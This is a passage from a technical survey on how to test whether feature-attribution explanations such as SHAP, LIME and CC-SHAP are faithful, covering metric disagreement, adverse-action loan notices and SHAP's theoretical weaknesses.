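Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between SHAP explanations within such a set are often artefacts of the explanation method. The figures support this, since a pair must pass two comparisons and would fail about 75% of the time if each were decided by a coin toss. However, the test measures the response to a small shift in one feature, while SHAP compares the input with background data and averages over sets of features, so a correct SHAP value can still fail. The test suits LIME better, because LIME fits a simple model around the input.

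LIME's near-perfect agreement is also hard to interpret. One feature may dominate in all the models, or LIME may obscure differences between them. Spieker and colleagues leave this open. LIME was slightly more faithful than SHAP on their own measure, which is some evidence that it isn't obscuring differences. The house-price models were all gradient-boosted trees, so they may not have differed much.

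### The same passage before and after training

This check is more precise when the model is fine-tuned, or trained further on new material, because the tester knows what changed. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, used it on methods that score how much each passage in a prompt contributed to a language model's response. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents and compared how the methods ranked passages before and after fine-tuning. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents the model had not been trained on.

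The rankings changed considerably, with rank-biased overlap between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods on the three models. Trinh and colleagues also measured whether the top passages mattered to the original model, by checking how much of the full context's benefit remained with only those passages and how much was lost without them. Their score is the geometric mean of the two shares. The results below are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and the single top passage.

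| Method | Consistency of ranking | Usefulness of top passage |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| TracLLM | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The least consistent method picked by far the most useful passage. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be consistent without being faithful, because a method can make the same mistake on both models.

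They also assume that a faithful method would give the same ranking before and after fine-tuning, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it once the model has learned the same facts. This assumption is more doubtful, because the fine-tuned model can get the fact from the passage or from its own weights, and either may be enough. Removing the passage then changes little, just as hiding one input of "1 OR 1" changes nothing. If the model relied on its weights, a low score for the passage is correct and the ranking ought to change, but if it used both sources, the low score is misleading. The scores could not separate the two sources. When Trinh and colleagues used them to label passages as familiar or new to the model, the best result was 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

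### Different methods on the same output

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because different methods use different scales, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

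Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The most basic is

feature agreement = |top k of explanation 1 ∩ top k of explanation 2| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two measures are the rank correlation over any features the user selects and the share of pairs of those features that both explanations put in the same order. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which makes agreement between explanations a goal of training the model, uses all six measures.

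Here are the two attributions for the loan applicant. Income and tenure are tied, so income ranks above tenure when a measure doesn't allow ties.

| Measure | Shapley against leave-one-out |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top one | 0 |
| Feature agreement, top two | 0.5 |
| Feature agreement, all three | 1 |
| Sign agreement, all three | 1 |
| Rank agreement, all three | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 |
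| Pairs in the same order | 1/3 |

Both attributions are correct, so even the worst possible correlation between them is not evidence that either method failed. They would agree completely if the lender gave separate points for income and tenure instead of scoring their joint effect. Training for agreement can likewise make a model easier to explain, but it does not show which method was right about the original model.

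For the main experiment, Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models of criminal risk scores, credit, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several inputs. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Sampling noise cannot explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the attributions to stabilize.

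Feature agreement looked better on the risk scores, but this was inevitable because the dataset has only seven features and the measure used the top five. Any two top-five lists share at least three features, and random rankings would average 0.71. On photographs, agreement depended heavily on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

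Part of the disagreement was predictable. On the risk scores, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The second pair estimates how much a feature contributed by multiplying gradients by the feature's value or its distance from the reference, and the first pair does not. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing these two kinds of attribution separately. Disagreement within a kind is more worrying because both methods are meant to measure roughly the same thing.

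Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, some of them newly recruited from universities, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned which explanation fitted the participant's intuition, a criterion that selects for plausibility. Of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

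### A written explanation and its answer

A language model can answer a question and then explain the answer in words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φ(j) of each input token (a word or piece of a word) for the answer.
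2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, Σ|φ(i)|, to get the token's share.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares.

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the explanation is more consistent. Suppose a language model approves the loan applicant, and savings, income and tenure contribute to the answer in the proportions 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The model's explanation would score 1 if all three contributed to it in the same proportions, and 0.66 if only savings contributed.

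Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models, all from 2023 or earlier, on five tasks with 100 examples each. On the three tasks in their main table, average scores lay between −0.21 and 0.35, so the inputs behind the answers had little in common with those behind the explanations. Versions trained for chat usually scored higher than the base models. On one task, the base version of Mistral-7B scored −0.08 and the chat version 0.18. Model size made no clear difference.

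Earlier tests were also run on the same models for comparison. One inserts a word that changes the answer and checks whether the new explanation mentions it. Another adds a mistake to the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The share of explanations that passed varied widely between tests, from 1% to 65% for a small Llama 2 model on one task. GPT-2 passed two of the tests on written reasoning every time and failed three every time, because its answers hardly changed after any edit.

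Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests compare parts of the model's behaviour with each other, without examining the internal process that produced the answer. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal routes that happen to use the same words of the input. Its explanations would then be consistent with its answers without describing how it reached them. CC-SHAP comes somewhat closer because it traces each token's influence, but it still computes the Shapley values by masking the input and recording the output. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

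A faithful explanation does not necessarily score high on CC-SHAP. Suppose an applicant asks whether the postcode affected the decision, and the model truthfully replies that it did not. The model has to use the postcode to write that reply, even though the postcode contributed nothing to the decision. CC-SHAP would lower the explanation's score because of this mismatch.

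## Choosing the tests and combining them into a score

One explanation method can now have a dozen or more scores. Four studies have compared these scores with each other, and the results don't fit the assumption that would justify averaging them, which is that every score is an imperfect measurement of the same quality.

### How far the scores disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied the statistics that psychologists use to check whether a test is reliable. They trained one network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and explained its outputs with four methods, including a version of SHAP, and with an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored the maps in three ways. Two scores remove pixels cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least relevant. The third removes 100 pixels one at a time and correlates each drop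 in output with the pixel's attribution. They computed each score twice, once replacing the removed pixels with the average colour and once with random colours.

One of their questions was whether a score ranks the explanation methods in the same order for every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement between rankings) / (disagreement expected by chance)

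An α of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the different scores of the same maps. They concluded that the scores can be unreliable for individual images, that the choice of replacement colour can change the results considerably, and that the scores were not measuring the same notion of faithfulness. A low α alone doesn't prove that a score is bad, because the best method may differ from image to image. But in that case a reader can infer little from a method's average score about the one explanation they have to rely on.

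The largest comparison is LATEC, a 2024 benchmark by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 scores to photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, using three datasets and three model designs for each. For every method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks on the 11 faithfulness scores varied less than random ranks would. For photographs, the ranks did in 44% of tests. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time at the chosen threshold, so the scores agree, but only weakly. An average rank can hide this disagreement. One method that builds its map from attention weights had an average rank of 7.5, although it came first of 17 on three faithfulness scores and last on another.

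The disagreement was about equally large for every dataset and model design, so a tester can't avoid it by picking a different network. The disagreement varied much more between explanation methods. The faithfulness scores agreed better than chance in every test of expected gradients (a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many references) but in no test of occlusion.

Agreement between scores doesn't guarantee that they are valid either. LATEC's three complexity scores, which measure how concentrated a map is, agreed better than chance in every test, but Klein and colleagues still distrust them. All three treat each pixel separately, so they rate a compact highlighted patch as more complex than a few scattered dots, while a person would see the patch as simpler.

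Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, used 14 scores to evaluate explanations of predictions on 2,000 photographs by one vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Only maximum and average sensitivity, which summarise the same set of distances, ranked the explanation methods alike. The six faithfulness scores showed no such agreement. This may be partly because Stassin and colleagues treat a large area under the curve as good in one pixel-removal test and bad in another, although both tests remove the highest-ranked parts first. If this is a mistake, it would reverse the sign of some correlations, but it couldn't explain why so many of them were weak.

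They also checked how often a score ranked the same one of two methods higher across images. Faithfulness correlation did so for two closely related methods on 54% of images, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A measure of sparseness did so for another pair on 98% of images. Faithfulness matters most here, but it is also the property for which a handful of images provides the weakest evidence.

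Tables of data show the same pattern. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (leave-one-out with the average as the replacement value) on 32 datasets, using two faithfulness scores. Faithfulness estimate correlates the attributions with the drops in output, and higher is better. Selectivity is the area under the deletion curve, and lower is better. These are the averages for the least accurate group of models, on cases that every model classified correctly:

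| | Faithfulness estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.632 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.57 | 0.634 |
| Feature ablation | 0.88 | 0.635 |

The methods differ widely on the first score but barely on the second. Pereira and colleagues point out that feature ablation and faithfulness estimate work in much the same way, so feature ablation's 0.88 partly reflects that similarity rather than the quality of its explanations.

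### Measurement error or different questions

Tomsett and colleagues' approach suggests that if every score is meant to capture the same property, disagreement between scores is measurement error, and the remedy is to discard the unreliable scores or average many. A 2025 study quoted by Shanklin and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from the same premise, finding that some faithfulness scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

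Shanklin and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that each test completes it differently. In their account a test consists of three choices:

- ν, the comparisons to make, such as the input with its top features removed
- ℓ, the rule for what counts as a good response from the model, such as a large drop in its score
- A, the way to combine the results, such as an average or a correlation

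The faithfulness score is then A[ ℓ(ω) ], where each comparison ω comes from ν. For example, comprehensiveness and the pixel-removal curves both score a large drop in output as good, but comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, while the curves average many. Infidelity also averages its comparisons, and faithfulness correlation computes a correlation across them.

The eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues examine fall into three groups, each corresponding to a different thing a reader might take an explanation to mean.

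| Group | Meaning tested | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The numbers predict how the output changes | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing these features changes the output | comprehensiveness, removal curves, noise added to the top features |
| Retained support | These features are enough, or disturbing the rest changes little | sufficiency, insertion curves, noise added to the other features |

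The proof that tests from different groups can conflict uses a model with four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing just one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. There are three attributions to compare, and the rationale for each is its top two features.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
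|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one test. The third attribution highlights the two features that matter least individually, but removing both lowers the model's score from 20 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the changes in which attribution does best don't depend on erratic model behaviour.

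These numbers are exact, so more sampling would not bring the three tests into agreement. This is the best argument for Shanklin and colleagues' diagnosis, and the loan model also supports it, since its scores conflicted without any noise. More generally, Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of numbers is not yet a definite claim, because it could be a forecast of what happens when features change, a ranking of the features, or a way of picking the top few.

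Measurement error is still a problem within each group. Average colour and random colour are both meant to delete a pixel's information, so if they give different results, at least one of them did it badly. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including the replacement value, can be part of the question in one setting and a source of error in another. Their account also covers only tests that compare model outputs. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject all eight tests.

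The two diagnoses call for different remedies. More samples and more scores reduce error, but averaging a dependence test with a support test gives a number that measures neither dependence nor support. LATEC's average ranks have this weakness. Klein and colleagues include many scores to avoid favouring one perspective, but the ranks still depend on how many scores of each kind the software libraries happen to offer. They do publish the spread next to the average and recommend looking at the individual scores.

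### Reasons for a refused loan

If the right test depends on the explanation's purpose, a legal setting should help to choose it. Shanklin and colleagues try this with the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject.

The duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to its official interpretation, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the passing score, or below the average for all applicants.

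The federal consumer finance regulator stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but the duty is still in force.

Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for these notices in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. It has three steps:

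1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Calculate the Shapley value of each factor, using an approved applicant profile as the reference.
3. Name the factors with the largest values.

The output is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that is higher for worse applications. Shanklin and colleagues show that picking the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximising a kind of faithfulness correlation. For every group of factors D, the tester resets D to the reference and records two numbers: the fall in log-odds and the share of the notice's factors that D contains. The notice's score is the correlation between the two, where a group of d factors out of m has a weight proportional to

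1 / ( C(m, d) × d × (m − d) )

and C(m, d) is the number of groups of that size. The procedure never mentions faithfulness, but it contains a choice of comparisons, a rule and a way of combining them, and a lender can be asked to justify each.

A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the natural reference is somebody who only just qualified. The regulation's first example and the purpose of showing applicants where they fell short both support this choice. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Suppose the applicant has six years of credit history, people who just qualify also have six, and the favourable profile has fifteen. Using the favourable profile could make credit history a leading reason for refusal, although it didn't separate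 this applicant from people who just qualified.

Joint effects are harder. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Here are three possible notices with their scores:

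| Notice | Average Shapley value | Fall if the applicant fixes both | Rise from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| late payments, inquiries | **2.75** | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| late payments, utilisation | 2.5 | **7** | 3 |
| credit history, utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The second column is a dependence test and the third is a support test, and a different notice scores better on each. The second notice is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. If the utilisation figure were recorded wrongly, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either factor in the bank's notice, but that notice would give the applicant no reason to check the figure.

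The Shapley rule avoids counting the same 4 points against two factors. But the regulation doesn't require amounts, so it doesn't particularly support dividing them up. Leave-one-out isn't a safe replacement, because it would name neither of two factors when each alone is enough to trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, but conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to explain why apportioned shares should decide which reasons an applicant sees.

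European law is less specific. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not prescribe a test of the explanation's accuracy. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so lenders should check the current timetable.

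### Ready-made scorecards

Organisations that want a single number can already find one in *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025), which rates types of AI model from 1 to 5 on five criteria and averages the ratings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the scorecard, which came from Aiceberg, a company where Novack was a product manager. Two of the criteria are accessibility, meaning how few resources and how little effort people need to get an explanation, and optimisation clarity, meaning how much the explanation helps engineers improve the system.

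| | K-nearest neighbours | Neural networks | Transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Comprehensibility | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Consistency | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Accessibility | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Optimisation clarity | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4.8** | **3.4** | **2.6** | **3.0** |

Novack based these ratings on judgement, not tests, and gave a one-line reason for each. They describe whole families of models instead of particular explanations. Transformers are neural networks, and today's language models are mostly transformers, so the same system could fit any of the last three columns. The faithfulness rating of 3 for neural networks covers both SHAP and LIME, although Pereira and colleagues measured large differences between the two on the same models.

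Averaging the ratings makes matters worse because high ratings on other criteria can offset a low one for faithfulness. Language models score higher than transformers overall, despite lower ratings for faithfulness and consistency, because their explanations are easy to read and obtain. With five equally weighted criteria, the worst possible rating on one of them lowers the average by only 0.8 points. An invented explanation rated 1 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else would average 4.2, higher than every column except k-nearest neighbours.

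A second version of the scorecard reorders the criteria to spell SCORE: sound, consistent, optimize, readable and easy. In *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough*, Novack says that the first two determine whether people can trust an explanation, and that the score will expose one that isn't sound and consistent, however readable it is. But an average can hide low ratings on those two criteria. Ratings of 1 for sound and consistent and 5 for the other three average 3.4, the same score neural networks received.

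If soundness is rated 1 and every other criterion is rated 5, the average is w + 5(1 − w), where w is the share of the score given to soundness. This average stays at 3 or higher until soundness makes up more than half of the score, so giving it more weight helps only if the weight is very large. Setting a minimum for each criterion solves the problem. If every rating had to be at least 3, neural networks would pass, transformers would fail on two criteria and language models would fail on three. Novack's advice that a medical system should score high on faithfulness and consistency fits minimums better than an average. The five criteria are a reasonable list of what to discuss before buying a system, and a buyer could use them without calculating a total.

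### A procedure

A tester should begin by writing down the claim that people will take from the explanation, as a sentence that could turn out to be false. The claim determines the tests. For a refused loan, the choices might look like this:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| These amounts account for the gap between the applicant and someone who just qualified | sum check, then infidelity over groups of features |
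| Correcting this entry would have improved the score | change that entry alone and rerun the model |
| These factors were enough for the refusal | sufficiency, with the other factors set to the reference |
| The lender would give the same reasons if asked again | repeat the explanation and compare the top reasons |

Two or three tests that match the claim are more useful than twenty that don't. A test shouldn't repeat the calculation that produced the explanation, as the faithfulness estimate metric nearly does when it scores feature ablation. If the claim is about what a network learned, the tester can add a check that randomizes the network's weights.

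Every test also needs a control, because a raw score has no natural scale. The simplest control is a random ranking. In the loan model, picking one feature at random gives an average comprehensiveness of (0.25 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.35. Savings, the top Shapley feature, scores 0.25, so it does worse than a random pick at identifying the feature whose loss would hurt the applicant most. On sufficiency, where lower is better, savings scores 0.40 against a random average of 0.57, so it does better than a random pick.

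Controls can reveal a useless test as well as a useless explanation. In Stassin and colleagues' experiment, random maps scored poorly on all the faithfulness tests. But they ranked first of all the methods on one complexity score and on the test that scrambles the network's weights, which they pass because a random map is different every time. A good result on either of these is therefore evidence for a real method only if the method also passes a faithfulness test. For images, an edge detector is a useful second control.

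A control is less informative when there are few possible explanations to compare. An explanation that names three features out of 14 is one of 364 possible choices, so beating 95% of them is some evidence that it is better than chance. When an explanation names one feature out of three, a random choice will match even the best one a third of the time, so the tester has to combine results from many applicants.

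The tester should next set a pass mark for each criterion, before anyone sees the results. A lender might require that the attributions add up to within 1% of the difference, that the named reasons beat 95% of random sets, and that the top reason stays the same in 95 of 100 repeated runs. These numbers are only illustrations, and the right ones depend on the consequences of a wrong explanation. Whatever the numbers, a good result on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. The tester should also report the share of individual explanations that pass, because Tomsett and colleagues' results mean that a good average can hide many bad cases.

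The last step is to report the settings. Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for this, but don't present it as an agreed standard. Their example is a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 features. They explain its predictions with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that calculates exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees.

| Item to report | Entry in the credit example |
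|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | boosted decision trees, probability of default |
| 2. What counts as a feature | the 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3. Reference | 1,000 rows of training data |
| 4. Value function | missing features filled from those rows, whatever the known ones are |
| 5. Path or sampling plan | exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| 6. Mathematical rules satisfied | the sum rule and six others |
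| 7. Approximation and randomness | exact, no sampling error |
| 8. Scrambled-model check | passed, similarity below 0.1 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability scores | infidelity 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71) |

The example shows that such a report can be short, but also that it can easily leave things out. Under item 9, a report should include at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, but the entry gives only infidelity. Without a control, a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. Item 7 lists no sampling error, but this is true only for the 1,000 rows chosen. Other rows might change the ranking, as they did in Hwang and colleagues' smaller samples. The checklist also has no item for the claim being tested, the control or the pass marks, so a tester should add all three.

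Software can do most of the calculations. Quantus, which Sarpong and Commey recommend, has the widest choice of metrics of the five toolkits Pereira and colleagues compared, with 27, nine of them for faithfulness. It accepts any explanation given as a list of numbers. Captum, the explanation library for the PyTorch machine learning framework, mainly produces explanations and includes just two metrics, but Quantus works with its output directly. Pereira and colleagues used the two together in their 2026 study. AIX360 has two faithfulness metrics, TorchRay has one metric for images, and LEAF handles only LIME and SHAP. Klein and colleagues released LATEC's code with 326,790 heat maps and 378,000 scores, so a researcher with a new metric can compare it with the existing ones without recomputing them.

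Using the default settings in such software is also a choice. Stassin and colleagues used them throughout and warn that they strongly influence the results. Quantus was also designed largely for images, so Pereira and colleagues had to convert each table row into image format, with one feature per pixel, to run selectivity on it.

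## Whether SHAP values pass

SHAP programs all compute or estimate the Shapley value. A program's result may differ from the exact value, and even the exact value may be a poor answer to the reader's question. More computing power helps only with the first problem.

### How the programs get their numbers

SHAP usually compares an input with a set of background rows from the training data instead of a single reference. To find v(S), a program keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, takes the remaining values from each background row in turn, runs the model each time, and averages the outputs. With 14 features and 100 rows, the full Shapley formula needs about 1.6 million runs to explain one applicant, so SHAP programs use faster methods.

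KernelSHAP works on any model and turns the problem into a regression. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, set out the method, which for a model with n features goes as follows:

1. Draw a set S of s features, at least one but not all, with probability proportional to (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ), where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size.
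2. Run the model to find v(S), and repeat for many sets.
3. Find the attribution φ for which v(none) plus the sum of φ over S comes closest to v(S), in mean squared error. The attributions must add up to v(all) − v(none).

With ten features, a given single-feature set is 70 times as likely to be sampled as a given five-feature set. A feature's own effect shows most clearly when nearly all the others are missing or nearly all are present. If the program includes every set, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. Otherwise it returns an estimate, and an accurate one can take thousands of model runs per input.

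TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees, whose structure makes an exact calculation fast. One version uses background rows and gives the exact SHAP values relative to those rows. The original version needs no background rows because, when a tree splits on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way.

DeepSHAP is for neural networks. It sends the difference between the input and each background row backwards through the layers. At a simple unit, it divides the change in the unit's output among the unit's inputs, in proportion to how much each contributed to the change in their total. This is fast but approximate. Suppose a network computes the joint effect in the loan model as

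0.40 × max(0, 2 × income + tenure − 2)

For every possible applicant, this equals 0.40 × income × tenure. Compared with the blank application, the total inside the brackets rises by 3, with income adding 2 and tenure adding 1. DeepSHAP therefore gives income 0.27 and tenure 0.13, while the exact Shapley values are 0.20 each.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that SHAP values can be calculated directly for a linear model with independent features. Each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. This is the easiest case for SHAP, and even its critics accept that the values make intuitive sense here.

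### Where the total can go wrong

Exact Shapley values and KernelSHAP estimates always pass the sum check, as the section on completeness explains, and TreeSHAP passes because its calculation is exact. Other estimators can fail if they use a separate random sample of orders for each feature and don't constrain the total. Suppose income comes after tenure in seven of the ten orders drawn for income, and tenure comes after income in six of the ten drawn for tenure. Income then gets 0.28 and tenure 0.24, and with 0.25 for savings the total is 0.77 instead of 0.65.

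DeepSHAP needs a suitable rule for every operation in the network, and an operation without one can make the attributions add up to the wrong total. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* sensibly keeps the software's built-in sum check on for DeepSHAP and treats any failure as a bug, not rounding error.

The background data can also change the total without the tester noticing. If the background has more than 100 rows, the SHAP software by default draws 100 of them at random. The values then add up to the gap between the output being explained and the average output over those 100 rows, which may differ from the average over the full background. The same study sets its options to prevent this sampling.

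### A feature and its exact copy

Suppose a model outputs the value of feature A and ignores feature B, which is an exact copy of A in the data. Both features equal 1 in half the data and in the input being explained. The output for that input is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the SHAP values for A and B must sum to 0.5.

The result depends on how the program fills in a missing feature. It can draw a value from any row (the marginal or interventional method) or only from rows that match the known features (the conditional method).

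| Features known | Replaced independently | Conditioned on the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of A** | **0.50** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of B** | **0** | **0.25** |

The columns differ only where B alone is known. In the data, A = 1 whenever B = 1, so conditioning on B = 1 gives an expected output of 1. Both pairs of SHAP values add up to 0.5 and satisfy Shapley's other axioms, so we can't use the axioms to choose between them.

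The software doesn't always match the definition of SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee's paper defines them by conditioning, which would give each feature 0.25 here. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, KernelSHAP draws the missing features independently, so it would return 0.50 and 0. The original TreeSHAP is meant to estimate the conditional average, but a tree that never splits on B contains no information about B, so it also returns 0.50 and 0.

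The argument for independent replacement is that it reflects what the model does. It always gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use, such as B here. Conditioning gives A and B 0.25 each whether the model uses only A or only B, so it can't show which one the model uses. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model ignores.

One argument for conditioning is that it can reveal discrimination by proxy. Suppose B is a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, and A is a neighbourhood code that matches it perfectly. A lender that uses A discriminates just as effectively as one that uses B, but with independent replacement B gets zero and an audit finds nothing. Conditioning also avoids impossible inputs. Independent replacement runs the model on A = 1 with B = 0, which never occurs. This is harmless when the model ignores B, but Kumar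 and colleagues give a worse example, a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing that feature alone produces rows that break this rule. A developer can even build a model that behaves differently on such inputs to make its SHAP values misleading.

Conditioning requires estimates of up to 2ⁿ conditional distributions for n features, and it makes the values depend on which columns are in the table. For the joint effect in the loan model alone, suppose half of all applicants have a good income and half, independently, have a long job tenure. An applicant with both gets 0.15 for each feature. Now the lender adds a second tenure column that duplicates the first. By the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, income rises to 0.17, while the two tenure columns get 0.07 each. Income now ranks above tenure, although the model gives every real applicant the same score as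 before.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If A causes B, then A gets 0.50 and B gets 0. But if B causes A, then B gets the whole 0.50, even though the model ignores it. The user has to supply the causal knowledge, and the quality of the explanation depends on it.

Independent replacement is the better default for scoring faithfulness, because an explanation that credits an unused feature misreports the model. This holds only if the model behaves sensibly on the artificial rows. Someone looking for proxies should calculate both versions, because when a model uses a proxy for a protected feature, that feature can get 0 under independent replacement and 0.25 under the other version.

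### Weight for irrelevant features, none for relevant ones

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to the exact Shapley values themselves. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

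One of the paper's examples has three yes-or-no features and one rule: if x1 is 1, output x2, and otherwise output x3. For the input (1,0,1), the output is 0. Fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantees that output whatever x3 is, and no other minimal set of features does, so x3 is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva treat all eight possible inputs as equally likely and average over the missing features. The table also includes a second input, (1,1,1), whose output is 1.

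| Features known | v(S) for (1,0,1) | v(S) for (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| x3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1, x2, x3** | **−1/4, −3/8, 1/8** | **0, 3/8, 1/8** |

For the first input, the irrelevant feature x3 has a SHAP value of 1/8. It raises the average output by 1/4 when added first or to x2 alone, and otherwise changes nothing, so its value is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/8. For the second input, x1 is relevant because x1 and x2 together guarantee the output, but its SHAP value is zero. Adding x1 to x2 alone raises the average output by 1/4, and adding it to x3 alone lowers the average by 1/4, so the two effects cancel.

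Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make the same argument with a four-feature decision tree. Changing any one of three features flips the tree's output, while the fourth belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features above two or three.

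There are good replies to part of this criticism. The value 1/8 for x3 describes an average effect, and somebody who knew only that x3 was 1 would be right to expect a higher output, 3/4 instead of 1/2. A positive Shapley value does not imply that the feature helped to guarantee the output. The proofs also show that misleading functions exist, but not how often training produces one. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves say that irrelevance is a demanding condition.

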